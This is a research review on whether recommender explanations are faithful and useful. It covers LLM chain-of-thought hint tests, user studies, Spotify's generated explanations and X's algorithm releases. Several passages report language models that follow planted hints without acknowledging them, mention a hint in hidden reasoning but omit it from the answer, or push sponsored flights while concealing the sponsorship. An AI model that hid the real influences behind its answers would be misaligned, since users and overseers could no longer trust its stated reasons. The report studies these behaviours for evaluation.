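2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a note that a Stanford professor favours it.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Check whether the model's reasoning admits that the hint played a part.

In 2025 Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Both are reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Although these rates are low, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) reports that reasoning models acknowledge hints significantly more often than other language models do.

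In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran the experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, and the models' responses acknowledged this in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and had little to do with model size.

Models reported using a hint in 79.4% of cases when it was a leaked answer key, 53.9% when it was an expert's opinion, and 35.5% when it was a claim that they had given the same answer before. The influences on a recommender, such as star ratings and popularity, probably resemble the expert's opinion more than the leaked key.

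The most important result for a recommender is that the models mentioned the hint far more often in their hidden reasoning than in the answers a user would read. By a rough keyword count, they mentioned it in about 87.5% of their reasoning but only 28.6% of their answers. GPT-OSS-120B mentioned it in 93% of its reasoning and none of its answers. A service that shows users only the final answer would leave out most of these admissions, and engineers who want the real reason should read the reasoning.

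These percentages depend heavily on the grading method. Young used Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge for the main figures. Grading with a combination of keyword rules and three other judges gave 82.6% overall and moved Qwen3.5-27B from seventh place to first. Young also measured 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, almost twice Chen's figure, and attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a looser definition of admission.

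Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to the test itself, arguing that an explanation that omits a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful. In the film example, "Because you watched B" is true but omits C, whose removal would also have put R first.

Researchers took cases in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it, and replaced its reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had mattered. By this test and a related one, more than half of the supposedly unfaithful cases were faithful on some models. They also asked for many explanations of the same answer. When the hint cited a professor, at least one of 16 explanations from one small model mentioned the professor in nearly 90% of cases. When the hint was hidden in metadata, asking for more explanations hardly increased how often the model mentioned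 it.

The objection holds for research on whether reasoning text has any connection to the answer. It helps a user much less, because a user reads only one explanation, not 16. If that explanation omits the influence that decided the recommendation, it misleads about as badly as a false one.

### Predicting what the model will do next

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, avoid hints altogether. They reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour on similar inputs. One model answers a question, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer. Another model then predicts what the first will answer for a patient who differs in one or two respects, once with the explanation and once without it. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

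gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If the predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09 / 0.30 = 30%.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, the gain ranged from 11% to 37%. Explanations of the same answers written by a different model helped less, even when that model was stronger, which suggests that models have some access to their own criteria. This is the best evidence that self-explanations contain information about the model's computation.

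In the same experiment, 5% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, misled every predictor. In one case, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car hit four men rather than swerve into four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve. The rate of misleading explanations for GPT-5.2 was 7.7%. If that rate carried over to films, a film service that showed a million self-explanations a day would show 77,000 misleading ones. But the study's tasks all had two possible answers, so the rate is not a reliable estimate for a recommender that chooses from thousands of items.

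### Self-explanations in recommendation

A sponsorship is the closest thing to a planted hint in a recommendation task. *Just Ask for a Table* (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, 2026) repeated an earlier study in which a language model acts as a travel assistant and its instructions mention that certain airlines sponsor the site. Ten open models recommended a sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average when it was about twice the price of a comparable one.

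In another version, the user asked to book a flight that was not sponsored. The open models brought up the sponsored alternative in 42% of cases, and in 72% of those they did not clearly disclose the sponsorship. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o concealed it in 69%. These are older or smaller models, and the experiment measures only disclosure, which is narrower than a full test of the stated reason. Still, it shows that a language model can recommend something it was steered towards without mentioning the commercial influence.

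The first attempt at this measurement gave 3% because the judge had read the models' hidden reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure. A team that tests its own recommender should give the judge only the text that users see. Maier and colleagues also found that when the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the open models' rate of sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0%.

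Brand names would make another good hint. In *Incumbent Advantage*, Chu and Hou (2026) gave three commercial models a choice of ten skincare products, one from a real brand and nine from invented brands, with identical ratings, prices and descriptions. The models chose the real brand in all 670 trials. Any self-explanation that credited the product's rating or ingredients would have been unfaithful, since all ten had the same ones. In a later experiment, adding an invented clinical trial to a product's description made the models choose a fictional brand in 73% of cases. A model that cited this trial as its reason would be giving a faithful explanation that relied on a false claim.

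Users also ask why a system rejected an item. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tested such explanations on factual questions about films and people. Each model picked one of several candidates and named a fact missing from the profile of a candidate it rejected. Rastogi then added a sentence supplying that fact and asked again. For example, if a model gave a missing running time as its reason for rejecting film R, the test would add the running time. A control added an irrelevant sentence of similar length instead.

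In one group of three small open models, the odds of changing the choice were about 3.6 times as high with the missing fact as with the irrelevant sentence, but a second group of models showed no significant effect. About 32% of the specific complaints were false because the profile already contained the fact. The irrelevant sentence also moved the choice more when Rastogi attached it to the rival the model had named than to an option it had not mentioned. Without the irrelevant sentence as a control, any edit that put R first would have looked like proof of the stated reason.

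Some recommenders now write out their reasoning before they pick an item, and researchers have begun to test whether that text affects the choice. *Rethinking Latent Reasoning for Generative Recommendation* (2026) describes a test on reasoning with three steps: analysing the user's history, describing their preferences and inferring what they want now. The researchers delete one step and measure how much less likely the model becomes to name the right item. They separately measure how much the step helps the model write the next one. The test can therefore identify steps that help the model write the next one but don't contribute to the choice.

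*From Interests to Semantic IDs* (2026) also checks the content of the reasoning by testing whether the interests it names are enough to retrieve the right item from the catalogue. If the reasoning named "slow dramas" and a search for slow dramas did not find T, the stated interest would be a poor account of the choice. There is reason to doubt such accounts. In *Implicit Reasoning for Large Language Model-based Generative Recommendation* (2026), recommenders trained to write a rationale first did no better than one trained only to predict the next item. Other teams report gains from written reasoning, but only after reinforcement learning that takes a lot of compute.

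Two other checks measure something different from faithfulness. *RobustExplain* (Zhang, 2026) alters a user's history in ways that happen in practice, such as adding accidental clicks, and measures how much the language model's explanation changes. Stability is useful when the alteration is noise, but if it removes B, a faithful explanation of T has to change. An explanation such as "popular this week" would be perfectly stable for every user, whether or not it was faithful.

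*Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* compares its system's explanations with the reasons consumers gave, and calls the agreement "user-side faithfulness". In this report's terms, that is closer to plausibility, because a consumer's reason for liking a restaurant may not be the recommender's reason for suggesting it. The paper also includes a more direct check, using four cases in which the researchers know in advance which places drove the recommendation. Four cases are too few to estimate how often the explanations are faithful, but the design is sound, and a service could build thousands of such cases from synthetic users.

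*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes a problem for every test in this group. A language model can give different answers and reasons in response to the same request, so a recommendation that changes after an edit may have changed by chance. The film service would have to repeat each request several times before and after the edit.

With that precaution, the service could run the hint test on its own recommender. It would add a line to the prompt stating that R is a sponsored title and, as a control, run the prompt again with a neutral line of the same length instead. It would then select the users for whom R replaced T with the sponsorship line but not with the neutral one, and read the explanations they would see. "Because you like war films" would be unfaithful, since those users' tastes were the same when T came first. Alternatively, the service can delete B from the history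 in the prompt, ask for the ranking again several times, and print "because you watched B" only if T usually loses its place. This test doesn't rely on the model to report its reasons accurately.

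## Testing explanations on users

An explanation such as "We suggest T mainly because you watched B" can pass every test of faithfulness to the model and still not help a viewer decide whether to watch T. Researchers usually use questionnaires to find out whether an explanation helps. The answers mostly reflect people's impressions of the explanation, so for most of the seven aims, giving people a task provides better evidence.

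### A task for each aim

| Aim | What participants do | What the team records |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Read the reason for T, then predict what the system would put first without film B | Share of correct predictions |
| Scrutability | Try to get fewer films like T by editing their history | Share who succeed, and how many edits they need |
| Trust | Accept or refuse a mix of good and bad recommendations | Good ones accepted and bad ones refused |
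| Effectiveness | Rate T from the explanation, then again after watching it | Gap between the two ratings |
| Persuasiveness | State how likely they are to watch T | Difference from a group without an explanation |
| Efficiency | Choose a film | Time taken, if the choices are equally good |
| Satisfaction | Say how much they liked the explanation | Average answer |

*Display Content, Display Methods and Evaluation Methods of the HCI* (2025), a survey of explanation interfaces, found that most studies measure users' perceptions, and that scrutability and persuasiveness are hard to measure in experiments. To measure transparency, a study typically asks users whether they agree with a statement such as "The text helps me to understand what the recommendation is based on." Users can sincerely agree even when the explanation is unfaithful to the model.

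Showing each person only one kind of explanation is safer, because asking people to compare several implies that some must be better. A group with no explanation is essential. A group that reads a placebo, such as a reason written for a different item, is nearly as useful, since it separates the effect of the content from the effect of having any text at all. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) includes explanations whose generator had no true information about the user or the recommender. If readers rate those as highly as the rest, the questionnaire cannot detect unfaithfulness.

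### Rating an item twice

The central design tests effectiveness:

1. Show the explanation without the title or poster, and ask for a rating from 1 to 5.
2. Have the participant watch the film.
3. Ask for a second rating.
4. Subtract the second rating from the first. A positive gap means that the explanation oversold the film, and a negative gap means that it undersold it.

An explanation can mislead users even when the average gap between their expected and actual ratings is zero. If one viewer expects to rate a film 5 after reading its explanation, another expects to rate it 1, and both rate it 3 after watching, the gaps are +2 and −2, which average 0. A team should therefore also report the average absolute gap, which here is 2.

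Ratings are also noisy. Lecture slides from the University of Michigan summarise an experiment by Dan Cosley and colleagues in which people who rated a film again gave the same rating about 60% of the time. A one-star gap for one viewer therefore means very little.

A more serious problem is that an explanation could shift the second rating towards the expectation it creates. In the same experiment, Cosley's team randomly raised, lowered or left alone the predicted ratings that users saw, and the users' own ratings moved in the same direction. If a viewer who would normally give T a 2 reads a flattering explanation, expects 4.5 and then gives T a 3, the measured gap is 1.5 instead of 2.5. In *Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025), people heard music after a cue predicting that they would like or dislike it. The cues shifted their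 ratings, particularly when they trusted the system, and their trust reflected its accuracy within the first ten trials.

One remedy is to delay the second rating. *Do Social Explanations Work?* (2013) put a substantial delay between asking people how likely they were to try an item and asking how much they liked it. Another is to have a separate group watch the same film without any explanation and use its average rating as the benchmark. The team should also assign the films, because if only people who choose to watch give a second rating, the data will leave out everyone the explanation put off.

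### The founding studies

Jonathan Herlocker, Joseph Konstan and John Riedl ran one of the first user studies, *Explaining Collaborative Filtering Recommendations* (2000). They gave 78 users of MovieLens, a film recommendation site, 21 recommendations, each with a different explanation display. Users rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to see each film. The best display was a histogram of similar users' ratings of the film, with the good ratings in one group and the bad ratings in another. It averaged about 5.3, compared with about 4.5 for no explanation. Several displays did worse than no explanation, including a complex graph that contained more information than the histogram.

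The study measured only persuasiveness. Mustafa Bilgic and Raymond Mooney made that objection in *Explaining Recommendations: Satisfaction vs. Promotion* (2005) and introduced the design with two ratings. They had 34 people rate books from an explanation alone, with title and author hidden, and again after reading the book's page on Amazon. They compared three explanations:

- a histogram of similar readers' ratings, modelled on the winner from 2000
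- a list of words in the book's description that matched the reader's tastes
- a list of the reader's own past ratings that had most influenced the recommendation

People overrated the books when they saw the histogram. Their estimates with the other two explanations were much closer to the later ratings. The histogram's failure is unsurprising, because a system that recommends what similar readers liked will nearly always have a favourable histogram, whether or not this reader will like the book.

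The sample was small and participants did not read the books, so their second ratings were only better-informed guesses. The study still gives some support to explanations like "because you watched B", since the most similar explanation it tested was the list of influential ratings. It also confirms that persuasiveness and effectiveness can conflict in practice.

### Reasons written by language models

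*Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2025) reports one of the larger recent experiments. The study recruited 1,401 people in the United States and kept 759 after excluding those who failed attention checks, answered too fast or admitted answering at random. Participants ticked which popular films they had seen. GPT-4 Turbo had generated recommendations from such lists, and each person was shown only films they had not watched. One group got no explanation, another got a generic reason about the film, and a third got a reason that tied the film to ones they had seen. All ratings below run from 1 to 7.

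| Averaged questions | No explanation | Generic reason | Reason tied to past viewing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency, trust, scrutability | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Persuasiveness, satisfaction | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 |
| Effectiveness, efficiency, helpfulness | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |
| Intention to watch | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

After adjustment for differences between people, such as age and how often they watch films, the tied reasons raised the intention to watch by 0.28 points compared with no explanation (margin of error about 0.03 to 0.53). The adjusted gain was larger on the first row, at 0.42, but on the two middle rows it was 0.17 and could be due to chance. Genre had a larger effect than the tied reasons, as people were 0.42 points less willing to watch a comedy than an adventure film.

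Generic reasons did not help, and in the simple comparison of averages, people were less willing to watch when given a generic reason than when given none. Each additional past film the recommendation was based on added about 0.1 points to the intention to watch, though some participants found the longer texts redundant.

Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 140 new participants. The effect on intention was larger, at 0.50 points, but with so few participants the margin of error runs from −0.18 to 1.18. The repeat is consistent with the main result but adds little evidence for it.

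People who received no explanation still tended to agree that the text helped them understand and trust the recommendation (4.94, first row). With a baseline that high, a rise to 5.38 is weak evidence of how much anyone understood.

Interviews with 30 participants also show why intention is an awkward measure of quality. A 32-year-old man said the recommended films didn't interest him and that he "understood the movies weren't for me". The explanation had helped him make a good decision, but this counted as a failure on the intention scale. The researchers did not ask for ratings after watching, so nobody knows whether the third group's higher hopes were justified. They also note that the language model treated films people had seen as films they liked.

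A Belgian study is more directly about faithfulness. *From latent factors to language* (Manderlier, Lecron and colleagues) uses a readable model that describes each person as a mix of five types of viewer and predicts a rating as the weighted average of the ratings those types would give. The researchers divided 326 students and staff at their university into four groups, and each participant judged three recommendations. One group saw no explanations. The other three saw explanations that a language model wrote from the types and weights, from films the person had rated highly, or from both.

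The model does not use a person's liked films directly when it scores a new one, so the researchers count explanations based on those films as unfaithful. Participants nevertheless rated these explanations as more transparent than the ones based on the model, agreeing more strongly that they understood why the film appeared and how the system worked. Both differences were small and only just statistically significant. Participants found explanations that combined both kinds of information less satisfying than either kind alone. Ratings of the films did not differ between the groups.

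This result is weaker evidence against faithful explanations than it looks. For the faithful version, the language model had instructions to spark interest and not to mention the types' weightings. It wrote, for example, that *Forrest Gump* might appeal because it "blends an epic and emotional story". Participants rightly complained that such sentences could apply to any film or user. The experiment therefore compared a vague sentence with one that named familiar films. A specific and faithful reason, such as "viewers who like dark psychological films rate this 4.6, and that describes you best", might have done better.

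The unfaithful reasons may also contain some truth, because the model learned each person's mix of types partly from their ratings. Refitting the model without a named film would show whether that film affected the recommendation.

### Trust that the system has not earned

The Belgian paper cites a review of 97 user studies of explainable AI by Yao Rong and colleagues, which found that explanations generally improve people's sense of understanding but have inconsistent effects on trust. More trust is not always better. *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) summarises research finding that people rely on systems more than the systems' abilities justify, but also abandon algorithms after seeing them make mistakes.

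In the table's trust task, accepting a bad recommendation and rejecting a good one both count as errors. Suppose the service shows ten films, six that suit the viewer and four that don't. Without explanations, the viewer accepts four of the good ones and one of the bad ones, which makes seven correct decisions. With persuasive explanations, the viewer accepts all ten, twice as many as before, but makes only six correct decisions.

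*Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites controlled studies outside recommendation with similar results. Explanations increased reliance on AI advice without improving decisions, and citations raised trust even when they gave weak support. For the home-buying market, *Measuring What Matters* (2026) suggests that services watch for a high acceptance rate followed by disappointing visits, which would be a sign of over-reliance. A film service could compare how many people start a recommended film with how many finish it.

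*Quality Without Usefulness* (2026) used a placebo test in which participants judged how large a model's error was. Everyone saw the model's inputs and Shapley values. Some also read a written explanation, either of the case in front of them or, as the placebo, of a different case.

| | No written explanation | Explanation of this case | Explanation of another case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 45.0% | 47.9% | 45.8% |
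| Average confidence | 3.81 | 3.95 | 3.90 |

The differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance. Wrong explanations raised confidence nearly as much as right ones, and the difference was not statistically significant.

*Beyond Satisfaction* (2025) cites a similar result for a system that recommends healthy choices, where empty reasons increased trust as much as real ones did. But in the paper's own line of research, people learning to solve chess puzzles scored significantly higher on tests after explanations they could act on than after empty ones. The researchers found this difference because they tested the learners' play instead of only asking whether they were satisfied.

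Some designs also reduce over-reliance. *First Impressions* (2026) cites one study in which displaying the model's confidence helped people adjust their trust, and another in which explanations with guided reflection improved decisions about diabetes. Both designs take more effort to use than a one-line explanation under a film poster, and few people will make that effort to pick a film.

### Spotify's written reasons

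Spotify has reported the most striking commercial result. According to Meta's *How Spotify is using Llama to create personalized recommendations* (2024), people were four times more likely to engage with a creator's content when they learned why it was recommended. Meta makes Llama, the language model involved, so it has an interest in the figure. *LLM-Powered Personalized Music Recommendations and AI DJ Commentary*, a summary by the machine-learning software company ZenML, gives a more cautious figure of up to four times as many clicks in some cases, with the strongest effect for niche content that listeners did not already know.

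Spotify starts from its ordinary recommendations and has a version of Llama write a short line about each. In early attempts that used prompts alone, the output attributed music to the wrong artists, got facts wrong and varied in tone. Spotify's editors then wrote sample explanations, which the company calls "golden examples", and kept giving feedback on the output. Engineers refined the prompts, trained the model further to follow instructions and tested it on scenarios designed to make it fail.

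One of the lines reads "Dead Rabbitts' latest single is a metalcore adrenaline rush!" It describes the single and contains nothing about the listener or the recommender, so it does not explain why Spotify picked it. It could still be useful because it gives someone who has never heard of the band the genre, which the cover art may not reveal. That would fit the larger effect for niche content.

Listeners click before they hear the song, so a click cannot show whether the explanation informed them or merely excited them. If 1,000 people see a song without an explanation, ten might click and five save it. If another 1,000 see it with an explanation, 40 might click and eight save it. Clicks quadruple and three more people save the song, but the share of clicks that lead to a save falls from 50% to 20%. Spotify may have the data to check this, since it knows which songs people finish, skip and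 save. To test understanding as well, it would have to ask listeners why they thought the song was recommended and compare their answers with what the recommender used.

### Does a useful reason have to be faithful?

Some researchers hold that an explanation succeeds if it helps the user. Friends recommend films by describing them, and a viewer deciding whether to watch a film gains more from "three hours long, mostly set in one room" than from an accurate list of 40 small contributions to its recommendation score. There is some evidence that making explanations useful also brings them closer to people's own reasons. In *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*, explanations matched consumers' stated reasons better after training that rewarded usefulness for prediction.

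Others hold that an unfaithful explanation misleads people even when they like it. Barkan and colleagues call fidelity essential for transparency and accountability, and *Beyond Factual Correctness* calls faithfulness a prerequisite for users' trust. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the placebo results if it describes how people behave, since people readily trust reasons with no connection to the case. It makes more sense as a claim that users should trust only faithful explanations.

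Feng and colleagues suggest that users may gradually lose trust as they notice that the system attributes tastes to them that they don't have. This is plausible but untested, because their participants answered in a single session.

Much of the disagreement goes away once the wording is clear. "Three hours long, mostly set in one room" is a claim about T, and it only has to be true. "Because you watched D" is a claim about the system, and a viewer may act on it. The scrutability task would show the harm directly if one group were told "because you watched B", another were told "because you watched D, by the same director", and both were asked to get rid of T by deleting the film named. Only the first group would succeed. Yet the second group might well rate its explanation higher on a questionnaire, because a shared director sounds like a good reason. Neither Feng's experiment nor the Belgian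 one included such a task.

A service can therefore use a helpful but unfaithful text as long as it doesn't present the text as the reason for the recommendation. Spotify's line about Dead Rabbitts would be acceptable under the heading "About this single" but misleading under "Why we picked this for you".

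## What delays explanations in a working recommender

To show each user a reason under "Why we picked this for you", a service has to find out how its recommender made that choice, while engineers keep changing the recommender.

### What a faithful reason costs to compute

SPINRec, the attribution method that did best on the removal tests, runs the recommender many times for each explanation. According to Barkan and colleagues, the cost grows with the number of sampled histories, the gradient passes for each and the reruns on masked histories that test the result. The following figures are an illustration, not measurements from a real service:

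- With 10 sampled histories, each needing 50 gradient passes and 50 masked runs, one recommended item takes 10 × (50 + 50) = 1,000 passes.
- A home screen of 20 items takes 20,000 passes.
- If 100 million users each open the home screen once a day, the service needs 2 trillion passes a day, or about 23 million a second.

For recommenders that score the whole catalogue in one pass, explaining the screen would take 20,000 times as many passes as filling it. Barkan and colleagues point out that the passes can run in parallel, but this shortens the wait without reducing the total computing.

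The simplest way to reduce this computation is to generate an explanation only when a user asks for one. If users tap "Why this film?" on one recommendation in a thousand, the number of passes falls from 2 trillion to 2 billion. The service then has to store the viewing history and model version behind each screen of recommendations, because the viewer may have watched more films by the time they ask.

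Explanations computed overnight can be shown instantly, but most are never read, and the next film a viewer watches can make them wrong. A trained explainer such as LXR needs one pass to pick a film as the explanation and another to check that the ranking changes without it, or 4 billion passes a day for the same 2 billion items. Its explanations are also less faithful to the model than SPINRec's.

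Written explanations add the cost of a language model. Spotify found a way to run the model once per item instead of once per user. Penha, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Contextualizing Spotify’s Audiobook List Recommendations with Descriptive Shelves*, describe the method, which produces rows of audiobooks with titles such as "Uplifting Women's Fiction":

1. A language model reads each audiobook's title, author, description and genre codes, and extracts descriptors of ten types, including mood, setting and plot device ("Enemies to Lovers").
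2. An ordinary recommender picks a list of audiobooks for each user.
3. The system ranks the descriptors of those books by how well they suit the user, drops near-duplicates and uses the rest as shelf titles.
4. It fills each shelf with recommended books that have the descriptor, in the order of the recommender's scores.

A film service with 10,000 titles would need 10,000 calls to the language model, plus one for each new film. Writing a separate sentence under every film on every screen would take 2 billion calls a day.

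The shelf titles are only partly faithful. The title "Uplifting Women's Fiction" correctly explains why the books on that shelf are grouped together, because they all have that descriptor. But the recommender may have picked those books for another reason, since it chose them before the system chose the titles.

### Stages that the explainer never sees

Even a perfect explanation of the ranking model doesn't explain why other items never reached it. Suppose the film service's catalogue includes film S, which the model would score 3.9 for our viewer, above T's 3.4. If S came out yesterday and the first stage retrieves only films whose audiences overlap with those of films the viewer has watched, the ranking model never scores S. "Because you watched B" explains why T beat R, but T came first partly because S was never retrieved.

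Retrieval can also change which watched film is the real reason for a recommendation. Suppose T entered the pool only because its audience overlaps with A's. In the ranking model, A reduces T's lead over R, so an explainer that uses only this model would never name A. But if the viewer deletes A, T disappears from the screen. To find this out, the service has to rerun every stage without A, which takes more computation than rerunning only the ranking model.

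X's feed has several such stages. X's *the algorithm*, the code repository from 2023, describes a light ranker for push notifications that cuts down the initial pool before a heavier model predicts what users will open. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5* traces a feed request through the much larger August 2026 release. X gathers a few thousand posts, keeps 50 after scoring and shows 35, and it makes five adjustments between the model's score and the final order:

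- It squeezes posts with more predicted harm than benefit into a narrow band just above zero.
- It can lift one little-seen post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around the 15th or 16th place.
- It multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625, the third by 0.4375 and later ones by less, down to 0.25.
- It multiplies posts by strangers by 0.75, along with replies and reposts from accounts the user follows.
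- It reorders roughly the top 150 for variety.

When X lifts a post to 15th place, it is trying the post out, so an explanation based on the user's tastes would be wrong even if it described the model's prediction exactly. Advertisements can then change the order again, because the default code moves ordinary posts so that advertisements appear next to suitable ones.

X also stores up to 750 scored posts for three minutes and can reuse them when the user refreshes the feed. A service that reconstructs the ranking an hour later would therefore use a newer history than the one used to rank the posts the user saw. The service can avoid this by recording, when it shows an item, the item's source, its score and every rule that changed that score. If X gathers 3,500 posts to show 35, also recording these details for every rejected post would take about a hundred times the storage, so a service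 may have to keep full records for only a sample of visits.

### Models change before anyone has finished testing

In March 2023 Elon Musk, X's owner, said the company would update its algorithm every 24 to 48 hours. Bekavac and Mayer count only two substantive updates to the public code after its first release, one in July 2023 and one in September 2025. In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a separate repository. In October, according to Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm*, Musk announced a ranking model that better predicts how long people will look at a post, and a retrieval model trained to find posts that people read to the end.

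The weights change too. Peter Mick, who posts readings of the code for other X users, reports in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE* that the weight on a predicted tap of "Not interested" went from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72 in early December, in four steps. The weight on a like was 0.5 in *A Like Is Worth 0.5* and 0.708 in Mick's December reading. If both readings are right, "Not interested" went from cancelling about 86 likes to cancelling about 79. It therefore counted for less relative to a like, although the change in its own weight would suggest that X had become stricter about unwanted posts.

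The recommender's weights would have changed before a six-week user study that started in September had ended. The film service can keep its results useful by separating the user tests from the removal tests. People need to test the wording and layout only once, because the same template can be used with a new model. The removal tests need no people, so the service can run them automatically on several thousand histories before each update and switch off explanations if too few pass. The job that retrains the recommender should also retrain any trained explainer.

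Changing a recommender's design disrupts explanations more than retraining does. A fast method for computing Shapley values on decision trees no longer works once a neural network replaces the trees. X describes its current system as having "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", which removes many of the named quantities that an explanation could have cited. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that decisions are moving into neural networks that even X's own engineers may not understand (*X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, 2026, on the January release).

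Labels from a language model also make recommendations harder to explain. Bekavac and Mayer report that Grok labels each post once and that the recommender reads the stored label. Running Grok on the post again may produce a different label, so an explanation that depends on the label has to use the stored copy.

### Reasons that a service may not want to show

A faithful reason can reveal something about other users. "60 of the 100 people who watched T also watched B" identifies nobody. But if only one other person has watched an obscure documentary, "the other viewer of this documentary also watched T" lets anyone who knows who that person is learn that they watched T. The service can require a minimum audience before it prints such a line, but niche films would then get no reason, although people know least about them. SPINRec compares a viewer with sampled strangers, so the service should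 print only the viewer's own films.

On shared accounts, "because you watched B" reveals to the whole household who has been watching what. Some systems also hold guesses that users would be surprised to see. Bekavac and Mayer found code that, when switched on, labels posts as left, right or neutral and counts how many of each kind X showed each viewer. According to a comment in the code, the label does not affect recommendations, and the released code is consistent with that. A page listing everything a recommender stores about someone might have to include such counts.

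Companies also want to protect trade secrets and keep spammers from exploiting the rules. Bekavac and Mayer accept that both concerns explain some gaps in X's code, but point out that outsiders cannot judge whether a particular omission is justified. In January 2026, X withheld its ranking weights "for security reasons", as Engadget reported, but published them that August.

People do search the code for ways to gain reach, so the concern about gaming is real. After the January release, one user wrote that X rewards people who "conversate", in a post that had more than 350,000 views. Thickstun told Engadget that nobody could draw such conclusions from that release. After August, people giving such advice could cite actual weights. Mick lists a copied link and a predicted reply between people who follow each other as worth 20 points each. In November X added labels for posts that push people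 to reply, share or click. According to X's description of one label, predicted replies to the post do not count towards its ranking. Mick could not confirm that the label already affects the feed.

How much an explanation helps manipulators depends on its content. "Because you watched B" gives a film's publisher almost nothing to exploit, since publishers cannot control what a viewer has watched. The rules for detecting spam are much more useful to spammers. Onyx Digital Intelligence's blog post *excluded to reduce gameability* (2026) reports that X's August code release contains the whole procedure for handling coordinated reply spam, including the step that sets a reply's score to zero, but not the instructions that tell the language model what to look for.

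The procedure also skips threads by authors with fewer than 1,000 followers and skips replies from government accounts with a grey badge. Users can now see and dispute these policy choices, and publishing them revealed little about how the detector recognises spam.

X pairs this with a page called Under the Hood, which shows people which labels on their accounts and posts may limit their reach. Business Standard reports that the pilot covers a random selection of accounts that are at least a year old and posted at least ten times in the previous month. Telling people which label they have without revealing how the detector works seems a reasonable compromise for spam, but fighting spam is no reason to withhold explanations from viewers.

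### What X's code explains

Bekavac and Mayer sort the parts of a recommender into four classes by how much outsiders can learn from the published code. In the first class, both the rule and its values are public, as with the 48-hour age limit in the 2025 release. In the second, the rule is public but the service may use different values, as with the factor of 0.75 for posts by strangers. In the third, the code only calls an outside model, and in the fourth, the part appears only by name. They put the parts that matter most, the ranking model and the Grok labels, in the last two classes.

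| Release | What X published | What was missing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Code, with example weights in a companion document | The model and its data |
| September 2025 | Updated code, with all 30 weights set to zero | The model, real weights, Grok's instructions |
| January 2026 | Rewritten code | The model, weights, training data |
| August 2026 | 10 to 15 times more code, with weights | The full-size model, rule-violation systems |

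Sources disagree even about the 2023 weights. The analysis that Bekavac and Mayer cite gives a reply the weight of 27 likes, but *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, gives it the weight of 27 *retweets*, and Engadget repeats that figure. The NYU page also counts a like as half a retweet, so its weight for a reply is twice as high. The figure of 27 likes is probably right, because the two sources agree on the weight of a reply that the post's author responds to, which is 150 likes in one and 75 retweets in the other.

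The January 2026 code gives the scoring formula without its weights. heise online's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* notes that users could tell that a reply raises a post's score and a block lowers it, but not by how much. For example, if a user would like a joke with probability 0.10 and reply to it with probability 0.01, and would like a question with probability 0.04 and reply to it with probability 0.03, the user can't tell from the formula which post scores higher.

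| | Joke | Question | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like counts 1, reply counts 1 | 0.11 | 0.07 | Joke |
| Like counts 0.5, reply counts 5 | 0.10 | 0.17 | Question |

Both sets of weights are consistent with the January code. An outsider who knows only that likes and replies raise a post's score cannot tell which of the two comes first, or why.

The second row uses the weights that *A Like Is Worth 0.5* found in the August release, so outsiders can now do the last step of the calculation, but they still cannot obtain the probabilities. According to Onyx Digital Intelligence, the documentation for X's small demonstration model states that the real model is larger, so running an attribution method on the small model would explain only that model. As the PhD researcher Ruggero Lazzaroni told Engadget of the January release, "we don't have the model that you need to run the algorithm".

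Readers also misinterpret the weights. *A Like Is Worth 0.5* explains that each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, not the number of other people who have taken it. People on X concluded from the weights of −234 for a report and 0.5 for a like that one report cancels 468 likes. But if the model predicts a 1 in 10,000 chance that the viewer will report a post, the report term is −0.0234, which roughly cancels a 5% chance of a like.

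X has everything that outsiders lack, so it could, on request, rerun its model without one of a user's likes and report what changed. The code release is useful to auditors but does not provide this.

### Engagement decides which explanations survive

Spotify's shelves went through two A/B tests, in which different users see different versions. In the first, Penha and colleagues replaced the "Audiobooks for you" shelf on the main home page with one themed shelf, such as "Overcoming Obstacles Audiobooks". Both versions drew on the same recommendations. With the themed shelf, people came across a wider range of books, but engagement was lower than with the plain one.

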